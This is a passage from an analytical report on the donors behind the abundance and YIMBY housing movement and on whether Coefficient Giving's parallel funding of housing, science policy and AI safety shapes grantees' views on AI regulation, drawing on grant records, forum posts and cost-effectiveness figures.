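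Zuckerberg's housing money goes well beyond California YIMBY. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company he set up with his wife, Priscilla Chan, made housing grants across California. *Advancing Housing Affordability in California*, a report by the initiative and the James Irvine Foundation on their grants, states that the initiative will keep a housing program in the Bay Area. Zuckerberg also runs Meta, which builds its own large AI models, and Arnold sits on Meta's board. If donors' interests shaped what YIMBY groups thought about AI, Moskovitz would be pushing California YIMBY one way and Zuckerberg quite possibly the other.

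Abundance Network's budget is much smaller than the national sums in Rosen's memo. According to Rosen, the network has 20 employees, with $4 million a year for its core work and another $4 million for five city chapters, plus $5 million for each election cycle. The San Francisco and Oakland chapters get $1.5 million each, while Santa Monica's gets $60,000. The network also has 120 "donor members," whose dues run from $500 to $5,000 a year, according to the Prospect. If all of them paid the maximum, they would raise $600,000, under a tenth of the annual budget.

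The rest comes from larger donors. The Prospect lists the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg; Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple; Jed McCaleb, also formerly of Ripple; Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch; and two of the three founders of the software company Twilio. Most had been involved in San Francisco politics for some time. Mission Local (2024) used campaign filings and tax returns to sort out the city's many new political groups, including Abundant SF, as Abundance Network then called itself.

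Some of this money comes from outside technology. *Abundant SF IE Committees*, a donation page for the Abundance Network's campaign committee, includes the legally required list of top funders. The Northern California Carpenters Regional Council is first with $376,000, followed by Larsen with $250,000 and Shear with $100,000. The Prospect names Larsen as the committee's top donor, and he may well have overtaken the union later. KQED reports that he put more than $1 million into San Francisco races in 2024, largely through a committee the network had created to support Mayor London Breed. But the carpenters' union had an obvious reason to want more building, and there seems little reason to expect a theory about tech donors to explain its money.

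### John Arnold

Arnold seems to be the largest donor to abundance causes outside Coefficient Giving, though nobody outside his organization knows how much he gives. Radio Free's hostile article *How Vox's New Silicon Valley-Funded Abundance Vertical* (2025) reports that his foundation also pays for all of a new section on growth at the news site Vox.

Some of his money goes to the Inclusive Abundance Initiative, the group that organizes the movement. It had $1.7 million in revenue in its 2024 filing year, according to Impala, a site that summarizes tax filings. Its funders included the Laura and John Arnold Foundation and the Raymond James Charitable Endowment Fund, and none of the listed funders appears to have given half or more. The Raymond James fund holds donor-advised funds, so at least one donor is not named. If Open Philanthropy's AI program made its $10,000 conference grant that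 year, the grant was about 0.6% of the initiative's revenue.

AI safety doesn't seem to be among Arnold's causes. *Arnold Ventures*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, lists criminal justice, higher education, health, infrastructure and public finance. Arnold looks for what he calls "orphan areas," fields that few other donors support. AI safety was such a field in 2015, but he evidently didn't choose it.

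### Jed McCaleb and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

McCaleb is the only Abundance Network donor with a documented record of giving to an AI safety fund. That fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pays for work on catastrophic risks, and its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. A 2021 call for applications, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, announced a round with money from Tallinn and McCaleb. The organizers expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million. Tallinn was the largest funder in that round, so McCaleb gave less than half, or under $6 million if the estimate held.

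McCaleb is literally a shared funder, since his money went to both causes. The case for any influence is weaker, partly because of the dates. Abundance Network started in 2022, after the round with McCaleb. The donors in the second round of 2023 were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). By 2025 Tallinn was the only donor, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. McCaleb could have lost interest in AI safety before he took up city politics, or he could have found other ways to give to it.

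The fund's selection process also left most of the choice of grants to people other than McCaleb, though he may have had strong views about AI. Several evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good additional money would do for every application as the grant gets bigger. A computer program then has the recommenders take turns giving out small amounts, each time to the application where that recommender thinks more money would do the most good. This produces a table of suggested grants, and donors can simulate giving each recommender more or less money before they decide.

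The Survival and Flourishing Fund now gives mostly to AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis of the 89 organizations in that year's round, found that 86% of about $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Longterm Wiki puts the fund's total since it began at $152 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024.

One of its grants went to a group near the abundance movement. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, which also covers the fund's other grants, lists $189,000 in general support for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, in July 2023. Open Philanthropy's AI program had made its first grant to the foundation a month earlier. The timing suggests that both AI safety funders liked the foundation's AI work, and neither would have needed an interest in housing or permits to support it.

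### The donors side by side

The table covers gifts to organizations and campaign groups but not donations to candidates for Congress. "None known" is only weak evidence that a donor gave nothing.

| Donor | Housing | Abundance or progress groups | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Collison | One of California YIMBY's four main donors, according to Rosen; $1 million from Stripe to the group and its affiliates, according to Pitta and Gyauch-Lewis | The Abundance and Growth Fund, according to Berger and Reid; the Institute for Progress, according to EA Forum | None known |
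| John Arnold | Part of a national total for housing, energy and transportation, according to Rosen | Inclusive Abundance, according to Impala; Vox's growth section, according to Radio Free | None known, and AI is not among his causes on InfluenceWatch |
| Mark Zuckerberg | California YIMBY, according to Rosen; other grants, according to the James Irvine Foundation | None known | None known |
| Ken Duda | California YIMBY, according to Rosen and SomaliScan | None known | None known |
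| Steve Ballmer | None known separately | $30 million a year, rising to $100 million, according to Rosen alone | None known |
| Chris Larsen | Through Abundance Network | Abundance Network, according to The American Prospect and KQED | None known |
| Emmett Shear | Through Abundance Network | $100,000 to its campaign committee, according to Abundance Network | No grants known |
| Jed McCaleb | Through Abundance Network | Abundance Network, according to The American Prospect | The 2021 round, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* |
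| Jaan Tallinn | None known | None known | Main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Collison, Arnold, Zuckerberg, Duda and Ballmer fund housing or abundance but, on the public record, not AI safety. Tallinn does the reverse. The evidence is strongest for Arnold, because his foundation publishes its fields of work. It is weakest for Ballmer, who is linked to the movement only by one line in a memo whose author now calls the numbers an estimate.

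Shear is harder to classify. He was chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023 and later co-founded Softmax, a company that works on AI alignment. He clearly takes the subject seriously, whether or not he gives to AI safety nonprofits.

Sam Bankman-Fried, an early backer of the Institute for Progress, also funded AI safety through the FTX Future Fund until his company collapsed in November 2022. In its first year or so, the institute had two backers who also funded AI safety, Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy.

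### The Revolving Door Project's map

On September 4, 2025, the day the second Abundance conference opened in Washington, the Revolving Door Project published a report on the movement's groups and funders, along with an interactive diagram of the connections between them. Its press release, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), presents the diagram as a guide for journalists and the public to a movement that is hard to define.

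The rule for including a group was broad. In the Revolving Door Project's *All About Abundance* (2025), a newsletter from the same day, Gyauch-Lewis explains that the groups he names were either on Inclusive Abundance's own list, its "Abundance Landscape," or taking part in the conference. One advantage is that the movement's organizers, not its critics, drew up the list. But neither text gives a rule for how close a connection had to be. Both a grant that pays half a group's salaries and an hour on the same panel count as connections, though their effects are likely to be very different.

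Henry Burke, who wrote the report, concluded that most supporters were comfortable sharing a stage with groups funded by "big tech figures, oil barons, and committed Trump supporters." That seems right but incomplete. The groups included Koch's Americans for Prosperity, the Cato Institute and the National Multifamily Housing Council, a landlords' lobby, but also Greater Greater Washington, a local group strongly committed to racial and environmental justice. Inclusive Abundance described its approach as "intentionally" big-tent and acknowledged that policy disagreements could surface as the movement turned to action.

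The list also included the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models. Being on the list doesn't show whether a group wanted to stop frontier AI training or deregulate it. Even a single group can be hard to classify. Gyauch-Lewis mentions the Foundation for American Innovation for its contributors to Project 2025, the conservative plan for a second Trump administration, but it had also taken AI safety money from two funders.

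People can also be listed as part of a network without knowing it. In the second leaked document, Rosen and Chellam named Klein, Thompson, Pahlka, the political scientist Steven Teles and the journalist Jerusalem Demsas as part of the community that had developed their analysis. When the Prospect asked, Teles said he was honored but had not been involved in the document or the fundraising. A spokesperson for *The New York Times* said that Klein had spoken at the network's events without pay and had no official relationship with it. A map linking Klein and Teles to the network would be accurate, since both had dealings with it, but it would show little about who influences whom.

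The writer Matthew Yglesias objects more generally to this kind of research. In *The billionaires funding degrowth*, Yglesias (2026) says that critics who "follow the money" suggest first that their opponents hold a view only because somebody pays them, and then that the funder has a selfish motive. He doubts both claims. Yglesias isn't neutral, because he co-hosts the podcast of *The Argument*, the magazine that Coefficient Giving has invested in. He also clearly thinks donors' money has effects, since his article complains that billionaires fund opponents of growth without giving it enough attention. His objection is still fair. Moskovitz has no obvious financial interest in rezoning Massachusetts, and a claim about a donor's motive needs evidence about that donor.

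The map is useful for finding groups to compare, even without any theory about motives, because it lists organizations with and without Coefficient Giving money together. A researcher could then look up what each has said about AI, which the map does not record.

### Did the movement grow from below?

Many abundance supporters reject the idea that rich people created their movement. According to Gyauch-Lewis, Paul Williams, who works on housing policy, argues that abundance is basically the sum of local YIMBY groups and that famous figures like Klein and Thompson aren't really part of it. Gyauch-Lewis finds this odd but says he would prefer Williams's version to the existing one, which he thinks bundles housing with AI data centers. Rosen also describes his work as building from cities up to states and then the federal government.

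The early history partly supports this reply. Sonja Trauss was arguing for more housing at public meetings around the Bay Area by 2014, according to Pitta and Gyauch-Lewis, before Open Philanthropy had made any housing grants. They add that Black civil rights groups had been fighting restrictive zoning for decades before her. But Jeremy Stoppelman, who founded the review site Yelp, was funding Trauss before the movement had professional staff.

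Rosen started California YIMBY in 2017 with Brian Hanlon and Nat Friedman, a technology executive, and tech founders paid for most of it. Abundance Network began with what *The San Francisco Standard*, quoted in the Prospect, called "a network of tech families." Both groups do a lot of work city by city with local volunteers and elected officials, but that doesn't make them member-run. A reader made this complaint in a comment under the published memo, warning that a narrow funder base makes a movement fragile and less accountable.

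Donors paid for the organizations that turned demand for more homes into a statewide and then a national program, but they don't seem to have created that demand. If funders influence what abundance groups think about AI at all, they are more likely to do so in professional organizations with few donors than in volunteer chapters that deal with local issues such as parking.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

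Anthropic could change the balance between these donors. The Nation gives November 19, 2026 as the date of its IPO. The co-founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and many other staff hold shares. Anthropic's staff have thought about AI safety more than almost any other group of new millionaires, so much of the giving will probably go to AI safety. It is unclear whether any will go to housing and abundance as well.

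There is little evidence yet that it has. Berger and Reid named nobody from Anthropic among the first donors to the Abundance and Growth Fund, though some may have joined anonymously. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total for donors other than Good Ventures doesn't show how much went to each cause. Insiders usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell shares, and tax returns come out later still, so even large gifts to housing groups this winter might not be visible until 2027 or 2028.

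Because Coefficient Giving has separate funds, an Anthropic engineer who cares only about AI can donate without paying for a zoning campaign. But a donor who trusts its staff on AI may ask them what else is worth supporting. Moskovitz and Tuna came to housing in roughly that way, with advisers who had looked at many causes.

Smith's headline put the coming boom in Silicon Valley philanthropy at $40 billion. If 1% of that went to abundance groups, they would get $400 million, more than three times what the Abundance and Growth Fund started with. The donors would be people whose company has to obey AI safety laws and has publicly supported some of them, unlike Arnold or Duda, who have shown no such interest. If the donors let somebody publish their names, a match between funding and views on AI would be more informative than it is now.

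## The funder's stated reasons for paying for both

Coefficient Giving funds housing, economic growth and AI safety, while most of the other large donors fund only one or two of these. Its staff have written at length about why. A funder's account of its own motives is weak evidence, since we wouldn't expect it to admit to buying allies. But this account includes numbers we can use to work out whether the staff could find housing and research grants worthwhile without considering AI.

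### How Coefficient Giving picks causes

According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, most philanthropists choose a cause because they know it or feel strongly about it, as when a relative gets cancer. Coefficient Giving's staff instead look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, which Berger (2025) defines in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. A cause is important if it has a large effect on many individuals, neglected if it gets little attention for its importance, especially from other philanthropists, and tractable if it offers clear chances to make progress. Tuna told Stanford PACS that neglect alone isn't a reason to give, since people may neglect a problem because it is very hard. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, treats the three qualities as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness.

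Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* that housing and AI safety both meet these tests because the people who would gain have no good way to pay or vote for what they need. Residents of an expensive city can vote to limit new homes, but the people who would live in those homes can't vote there yet. An AI company that prevents a catastrophe pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everybody, so it will spend too little on prevention.

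This reasoning has also led Coefficient Giving to fund campaigns for better treatment of chickens and against lead poisoning. Its chicken welfare grants aren't generally seen as a way to win support for AI safety. A funder with a general method for finding neglected problems will end up with an odd collection of causes, which can be explained without a hidden link between any two of them.

Coefficient Giving judges these causes by different standards. According to its *Worldview Diversification*, it divides its money among four "worldviews," which differ in moral priorities, kinds of evidence and how soon results should appear. It does this because staff are unsure which is the most promising and have enough money to support several. Housing and research belong with global health, where staff estimate each grant's benefit per dollar. AI safety belongs with engineered pandemics and other global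 catastrophes, where there is no track record to calculate from.

In his 2025 letter, Berger wrote that the organization still faces some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews. The abundance and AI programs therefore compete to some extent for Good Ventures' money, even if they also support each other.

### What a new home is worth

Staff who judge housing and research grants measure benefits in "Open Phil dollars," a unit that Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) explains. One Open Phil dollar is the benefit of giving $1 to somebody in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. The staff assume that a given percentage rise in income does everyone the same amount of good, so they value a rise of x at $50,000 × ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 10% rise counts as about $4,800 for anybody. Giving a 10% rise to someone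 who lives on $500 a year costs only $50, so a dollar does nearly 100 times as much good for that person as for the American. They value saving a year of healthy life at $100,000.

A grant now has to return slightly over 2,000 times its cost in this unit. The bar used to be 100 times, which Coefficient Giving illustrated with an advocacy campaign that costs $1 million and saves the government $100 million. The same campaign would now have to save about $2 billion.

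In March 2025, readers of the EA Forum asked about the new Abundance and Growth Fund, and Berger explained how housing grants can meet the bar. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good. Berger wrote that the staff value one additional home in a very restricted American metropolitan area at just over $400,000. At a bar of about 2,100 times, a grant is worth making if it produces a home for every $190 or so (400,000 ÷ 2,100), which Berger rounded to $200.

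Building a home costs far more than $200, so the figure makes sense only for advocacy, where a small group may change a law and let private builders put up thousands of homes with their own money. The $600,000 grant to Abundant Housing Massachusetts, for example, would need to lead to about 3,000 homes that nobody would otherwise have built. The staff would also accept a 10% chance of 30,000 homes, since they count expected homes.

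The $400,000 covers several benefits. People who move to a productive city earn more, and so do some of those already there. Denser cities have a smaller carbon footprint per home, and research suggests that they produce more inventions, although Berger called innovation a relatively small part of the case. When a reader asked where the number came from, Berger cited a long internal report that the staff hadn't thought outsiders would want, and said he would look into publishing it. An older grant description includes a simpler version of the calculation. Outsiders know roughly which benefits the staff count, but not how much of the $400,000 comes from each.

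Any estimate of this kind also depends on how much credit the grantee deserves, as in Open Philanthropy's published example about testing paint for lead. Its staff estimated that a cheap handheld test would be worth $3.6 billion in Open Phil dollars for each year it was in use. They gave the people developing the test 10% of the credit, with a plausible range of 5% to 20%, because regulators and campaigners would do the rest. They then multiplied by eight, because the grant would speed up development by eight years, and subtracted a fifth to account for other funders. This made the $350,000 project worth about 6,500 times its cost. Even at 5% credit, it would clear the bar.

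City of Yes, the New York zoning reform, is expected to produce 80,000 homes. If each is worth $400,000, the reform is worth $32 billion, and under such assumptions a funder that deserved all the credit could have justified spending up to about $15 million on it. With 5% of the credit, the limit falls to less than $800,000. It falls further if New York would have passed a similar reform a few years later anyway.

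For the whole program to pass the test of $200 a home, the almost $27 million that went to housing by March 2025 would have to produce about 135,000 homes. In his 2025 letter, Berger credits grantees with leading the campaigns for City of Yes and for SB 79, a 2025 California law, which he expects to allow hundreds of thousands of homes. If the grants deserve a large part of the credit and builders use the new rules, the program passes today's bar. If they deserve only a tenth, it probably doesn't, though the older grants were held to a lower bar.

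This calculation doesn't include goodwill toward AI safety as a benefit. The staff also weigh "strategic considerations" that their calculations leave out, so we can't rule out AI as an additional reason for the housing grants. But the grants can look worthwhile for their effects on housing alone, at least to somebody fairly optimistic about what advocates achieve.

### What research is worth

Berger told the forum that the staff value ordinary funding for science at 70 times its cost, far below the bar of 2,100. To meet the bar, an innovation policy grant, such as one to a science policy group, has to do about 30 times as much good as the same money spent on research (2,100 ÷ 70). Suppose a $1 million campaign persuades an agency with a $10 billion research budget to choose projects slightly better. If the improvement equals another 0.3% of the budget for one year, it is worth $30 million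 of research, and the campaign just meets the bar.

The 70 assumes that long-run gains in health and income ultimately come from research, and that new ideas made in rich countries eventually benefit everyone. Because those benefits take decades to spread, the staff reduce their value substantially. Economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers calculated that research returns about $14 for every dollar spent. Berger and Oehlsen report that colleagues found larger returns when they included the spread of ideas between countries. Clancy, the head of the abundance fund, estimated returns of 50 to 330 times, depending on the model and on how much harm he expected from science. A policy grant has to be 42 times as good as ordinary research funding if the return is 50, but only about six times as good if it is 330.

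One forum reader said he struggled to see how a grant could become 30 times more effective. Berger replied that skepticism was reasonable, but that the staff think they "sometimes can" find such grants. Some directly fund research that few others fund, on diseases that mostly affect poor people. Others are for policy and advocacy.

A later commenter thought the whole area was many orders of magnitude worse than other uses of the money, and pointed to the $14 return. That return would be about 150 times too low. The staff agree that ordinary research funding falls short, so the disagreement is about how much more advocates can achieve. There is little evidence on this, and the answer depends on whether advocates have a few large successes.

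Several readers asked why a fund that aims to help humanity works mainly in the United States, one of the richest countries. Berger's answer for research is that ideas spread. That answer is weaker for housing, because the main benefits of a new home in Boston go to people in or near Boston. The staff value a dollar of these benefits much less than a dollar of gains to the very poor, and their case for housing grants relies on advocacy being cheap.

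In *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, Plant (2022) objects to the method more generally, writing that in practice it compares only two outcomes, higher income and additional years of life. Anyone who thinks a home near family or a shorter commute matters mostly because it makes people happier will find the $400,000 hard to interpret.

### The case for AI safety

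Coefficient Giving seems not to have published any equivalent of the $200 home for AI safety. It argues instead from the size of the danger and the shortage of money. In 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They expected the results to be mostly good, and still do. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the three dangers that worry them most. People could use AI to design biological weapons or to keep a dictatorship in power, humanity could lose control of AI agents, and military technology could change so fast that governments stumble into a war.

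In October 2025 Coefficient Giving renamed its AI program "Navigating Transformative AI." Its *AI Program Update* (2025) gives three reasons for concentrating on catastrophes: markets undersupply protection from them, competition pushes companies to cut corners, and governments have been slow. The same month, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. It also claimed that Coefficient Giving's staff could usually offer other donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best AI grant. That claim compares AI grants only with each other, not with housing grants.

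By 2026 the leaders had a more personal reason: they had underestimated AI. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that people who expected very advanced AI soon had made much better predictions than he had. Tuna says she changed her mind by watching the progress and trusting the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument. In September, Berger told Smith that guardrails for AI are "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

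The method on this side depends heavily on the judgment of a few people, who have sometimes been wrong. Berger admitted in 2025 that the organization had spent too slowly on technical AI safety research, committing only about $50 million in 2024. It had struggled to hire senior people, and its staff, disappointed by earlier grants, took too long to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful.

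Coefficient Giving wants roughly what many abundance supporters want from governments. Berger and Oehlsen complain that environmental reviews now delay clean energy and that ethics boards hold up harmless studies for months. On AI, they are usually skeptical of rules that wouldn't reduce the worst risks, and they think many proposals about smaller harms are too restrictive. But they value proposals that require large developers to adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53. An abundance writer could easily agree with them, favoring both fewer permit requirements for building and a few firm duties for the biggest AI companies, without receiving a grant.

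Coefficient Giving has also paid people who disagree with it. It gave the top prize in its essay contest on AI risk to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged the staff's views. It funded both sides of a dispute about whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that he wanted to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors." These examples are from AI research, where an awkward finding is useful to the funder. We can't infer from them whether a housing group could attack AI safety laws and keep its grant.

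### Whose money it is

Coefficient Giving says it is becoming less like a single funder with a single plan, which could easily use one cause to help another. Berger wrote in March 2025 that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. He called their dollars "not fungible," meaning staff couldn't treat a housing donor's money as available for AI. He added that the organization had no clear principles yet for the harder problem of outside donations leading Good Ventures to shift its own money. If an outside donor puts $10 million into housing, Good Ventures might put $10 million less into housing and more into AI, and the outside donor would unintentionally have helped pay for AI safety.

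Good Ventures seems to have done the opposite with the Abundance and Growth Fund. Berger told the forum that its spending on the area would rise from about $15 million a year to about $20 million. That increase is small if the aim was to win over a political movement, though the fund also gave the staff control of the matching money.

The source of money also matters in policy work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal for more donors explains that a conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative funders, and a European group from European ones. Many of its leading AI grantees want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their money, so each dollar from another donor lets them accept about one more from Good Ventures. The staff clearly believe that a funder's name affects a grantee's reputation, but they don't mention any effect on the grantee's opinions.

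Good Ventures also turns down some AI policy groups that the staff like. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI policy team, wrote around the end of 2024 that Good Ventures didn't see itself as the right funder for some right-of-center AI advocacy. He added that the boundary was fuzzy and his team recommended such groups to other donors. This may explain the July 2024 exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation, though the grant record doesn't include a reason. If so, Good Ventures chose to stop funding AI safety advocacy at a group that also works on permits.

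Berger and Oehlsen describe the foundation as one of the "progress-oriented think tanks" that the innovation policy program has supported, alongside the Institute for Progress, but all the published grants to the foundation came from the AI program. Either the innovation program also made a grant that isn't in the public records, or Berger and Oehlsen weren't careful about which program had paid. In the first case, both programs would have funded the foundation, and the lack of known innovation money would be a poor argument against the shared-money theory.

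### Faster science and its dangers

Paying to speed up new technology looks strange if that technology could kill millions of people. One forum commenter thought it quite unclear whether speeding up science currently does any good, and wanted the money to go to protective technologies first. Berger and Oehlsen reply that safety is part of progress, an idea they take from Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress. Self-driving cars, for example, became useful by becoming safer. Accidents can also turn the public against a technology. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they write, no new American nuclear plant came online for 30 years.

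This last example isn't quite right. Dozens of reactors already under construction opened in the 1980s. Orders for new ones dried up, but they had been falling since the mid-1970s, partly because of cost. The accident did make nuclear power harder to build, so the example still supports the general point, though less strongly.

Berger and Oehlsen concede that the two aims sometimes conflict, and they give more detail about biology than about AI. Clancy had the same worry about his own program, which funds metascience. In a podcast interview, he gave a hypothetical example in which better ways of choosing research projects make science 10% faster, putting it a year ahead after ten years. A cheap kit for engineering viruses that was due in year ten would then arrive in year nine, giving the world an extra year of danger. If the danger is great enough, it could cancel out the gains from getting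 everything else sooner.

Clancy's report *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* compares these gains and losses. For the gains, he assumed that research takes 20 years to become usable technology and then more time to spread around the world. For the losses, he used a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and forecasters with good records estimated new dangers from technology. He also reduced the value of all future gains and losses by 2% a year, so a benefit 20 years away keeps about two-thirds of its value and one 100 years away about 13%.

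Clancy meant the 2% as the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, not as a judgment that future people matter less. He based it on estimates of when transformative AI might arrive, estimates of other disasters, and past breaks in economic growth. The value that Clancy, the head of the abundance fund, puts on science therefore already accounts for the possibility of radical AI, though only as a reason to ignore the distant future.

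Clancy found that the benefits of science far exceed the forecast harms if we leave out very unlikely but enormous disasters. Berger and Oehlsen say there is no principled reason to leave them out. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate the biological risks of the coming decades, and Berger and Oehlsen find this view unusually plausible. Clancy's report therefore doesn't settle whether faster science is good for the world.

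Clancy, an economist, also asked whether faster science could offset its own risks by making the world safer. He used the yearly fall in death rates to estimate how much protection an extra year of science might provide, and found it too small to matter much in his model. The question would be irrelevant if slowing science could no longer delay the danger. This could be the case if published papers already contain the knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus, and AI models only have to become good enough to explain it. Clancy put the chance that we are already too late at about 50%.

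As a compromise, Coefficient Giving directs about 20% of its metascience grants to work that should help with biosecurity. Its staff believe this is enough for the grants as a whole to reduce biological risk, but Berger and Oehlsen don't show how they arrived at 20%. Still, this is a documented case of the organization's worries about catastrophe changing what its abundance program funds.

Berger and Oehlsen mention no similar arrangement for AI. The fund's work on energy permits could make it easier to power data centers, and its work on high-skill immigration could speed up AI research. They present the immigration grants as a way to bring the best AI talent to the United States and other democracies. They argue that companies already have huge incentives to improve AI, so a philanthropist adds little, and that their AI money does more good on safety. They are probably right that grants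 have little effect on the pace of AI. Their position also means that an abundance grantee could use the fund's money to speed up AI and still be doing what the funder intended.

#### What the abundance team says about AI

Clancy is skeptical that AI will cause explosive economic growth. Programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learned quickly because they could play against themselves millions of times. He argues that most useful knowledge can't be gained that way. A new drug, for example, has to be tested in real patients, who take time to get better or worse. Research may also have to wait for materials or equipment. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect much faster change than Clancy does, though someone who shares his view could still fear that AI will be used to make a virus.

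The abundance team as a whole has said very little on the subject. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) lists energy, health care, state capacity and economic dynamism as possible new areas, and leaves out AI. Coefficient Giving's post introducing the team's blog does the same. Dylan Matthews, who joined the team from Vox, created that site's *Future Perfect* section on how to do the most good, but he works on state capacity and new areas. The team's publications give housing groups hardly any hint of what to think about AI safety laws.

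### Other motives that observers suggest

On the forum, one commenter guessed that the staff's unstated aim was to help build a political alternative to Donald Trump. He reasoned that Trump's policies were bad for foreign aid and for AI, and that "abundance" could give Democrats a better message. Another commenter replied that Moskovitz already gives openly to Democrats and has no need to hide it. The fund's announcement supports part of the political theory, since Coefficient Giving launched the fund partly because changes in national politics had "created an opening" for these issues. That explains the timing, though, and any advocacy funder might say the same.

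Another commenter, who liked the fund, came closest to the shared-money theory. He wrote that popular policies like cheaper housing would earn goodwill, connect Coefficient Giving with other funders, and perhaps put people sympathetic to effective altruism into positions of power. He gave AI as one reason influence over governments now matters so much, and thought it would be unwise for the staff to admit to such a plan. The theory is very hard to test if a lack of evidence can be explained this way.

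In a review published on March 6, 2025, Berger wrote that politicians had lost interest in AI safety and that a well-organized lobby had formed against it, and he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. The abundance fund opened five days later. The timing suggests a connection, but Berger described the coming fund only as a pooled fund on "a different topic," in a passage about finding more donors, and the staff had already been funding housing reform for ten years.

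There is better evidence that Coefficient Giving has used the abundance grants to improve the AI program's image. When it renamed the AI program, it complained that people mistook it for an opponent of technology, and it cited its funding of science and abundance policies to correct them. An AI grantmaker can tell a skeptical senator that the same organization funds efforts to speed up building. The grants started long before anyone used them this way, so image can't have been the original motive, but it could be a reason to continue them.

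Other members think the fund is bad for the movement's reputation. One objected that Coefficient Giving had sponsored the 2025 Abundance conference, whose speakers included a man promoting "deportation abundance." The same person worried that conservative AI think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation were speeding up the AI race. Another commenter worried more about managers taking on too much than about the money.

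The simplest rival theory is that Moskovitz and Tuna fund the cause because they like it. Their preferences must matter, since Good Ventures decides which causes are open to funding. Outsiders can learn little about those preferences, because Moskovitz has said he won't explain particular decisions. He feels that critics use whatever he tells them as ammunition. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote on the forum. The published reasons are therefore mainly the staff's, and the donors may have others.

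### Financial interests

A funder that campaigns for AI rules while owning shares in AI companies could profit from those rules. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies instead of making grants. For example, it supported Theorem, now a startup, when Theorem was a nonprofit developing ways to prove that computer code is correct.

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it will give any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated purpose is to keep the AI policy work credibly independent, so by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in the companies it funds. This removes most of the conflict of interest involving those companies, but a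 little remains because Coefficient Giving is a large donor to the charity and would have less to pay for if the shares became valuable.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He and Tuna have reportedly since moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, they wouldn't profit from it personally, though their giving could still grow with Anthropic's share price.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* for staff requires grant investigators to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle any conflict, from telling the other approvers to taking the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list or use inside information, and they must disclose any gift worth more than $50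 that they can't refuse. The organization generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

Staff and grantees in these small fields know each other well, so such conflicts are common. Berger disclosed in his 2025 letter that his wife had joined MATS, an AI safety grantee, as a research manager. When Clancy became permanent head of the abundance fund in May 2025, he was also a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, the largest recipient of innovation policy money. Coefficient Giving mentioned the fellowship in its announcement but didn't say whether it was paid or who would decide on the institute's next grant. Clancy and the institute would probably agree about most things even if no money were involved, and ties like this make it hard to tell which influences the other.

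The new donors from AI companies will raise the question again on a much larger scale. Anthropic's co-founders have promised shares worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut price, the Associated Press reports, and many employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until next spring. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) links the next wave of safety money to the stock market listings of two AI companies. She points out that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents. If much of the money for such investigations comes from Anthropic shares, critics will ask whether Anthropic gets the same scrutiny as its competitors. The staff policy doesn't address that concern because it doesn't apply to donors.

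## What funded and unfunded groups have said about AI law

If the shared funding had won allies for AI safety, some of them should have spoken up when lawmakers debated AI bills. American legislators have debated such bills since 2024, and groups have put their positions on record by signing letters, testifying, and registering as supporters or opponents. This section compares nine organizations. The Institute for Progress, the Niskanen Center, California YIMBY and YIMBY Action have received money from Coefficient Giving, but for work on innovation, immigration or housing. The Abundance Institute, Chamber of Progress, the Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity have other backers. The Foundation for American Innovation fits neither set, because its known grants came from Coefficient Giving's AI program.

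### What the state laws require

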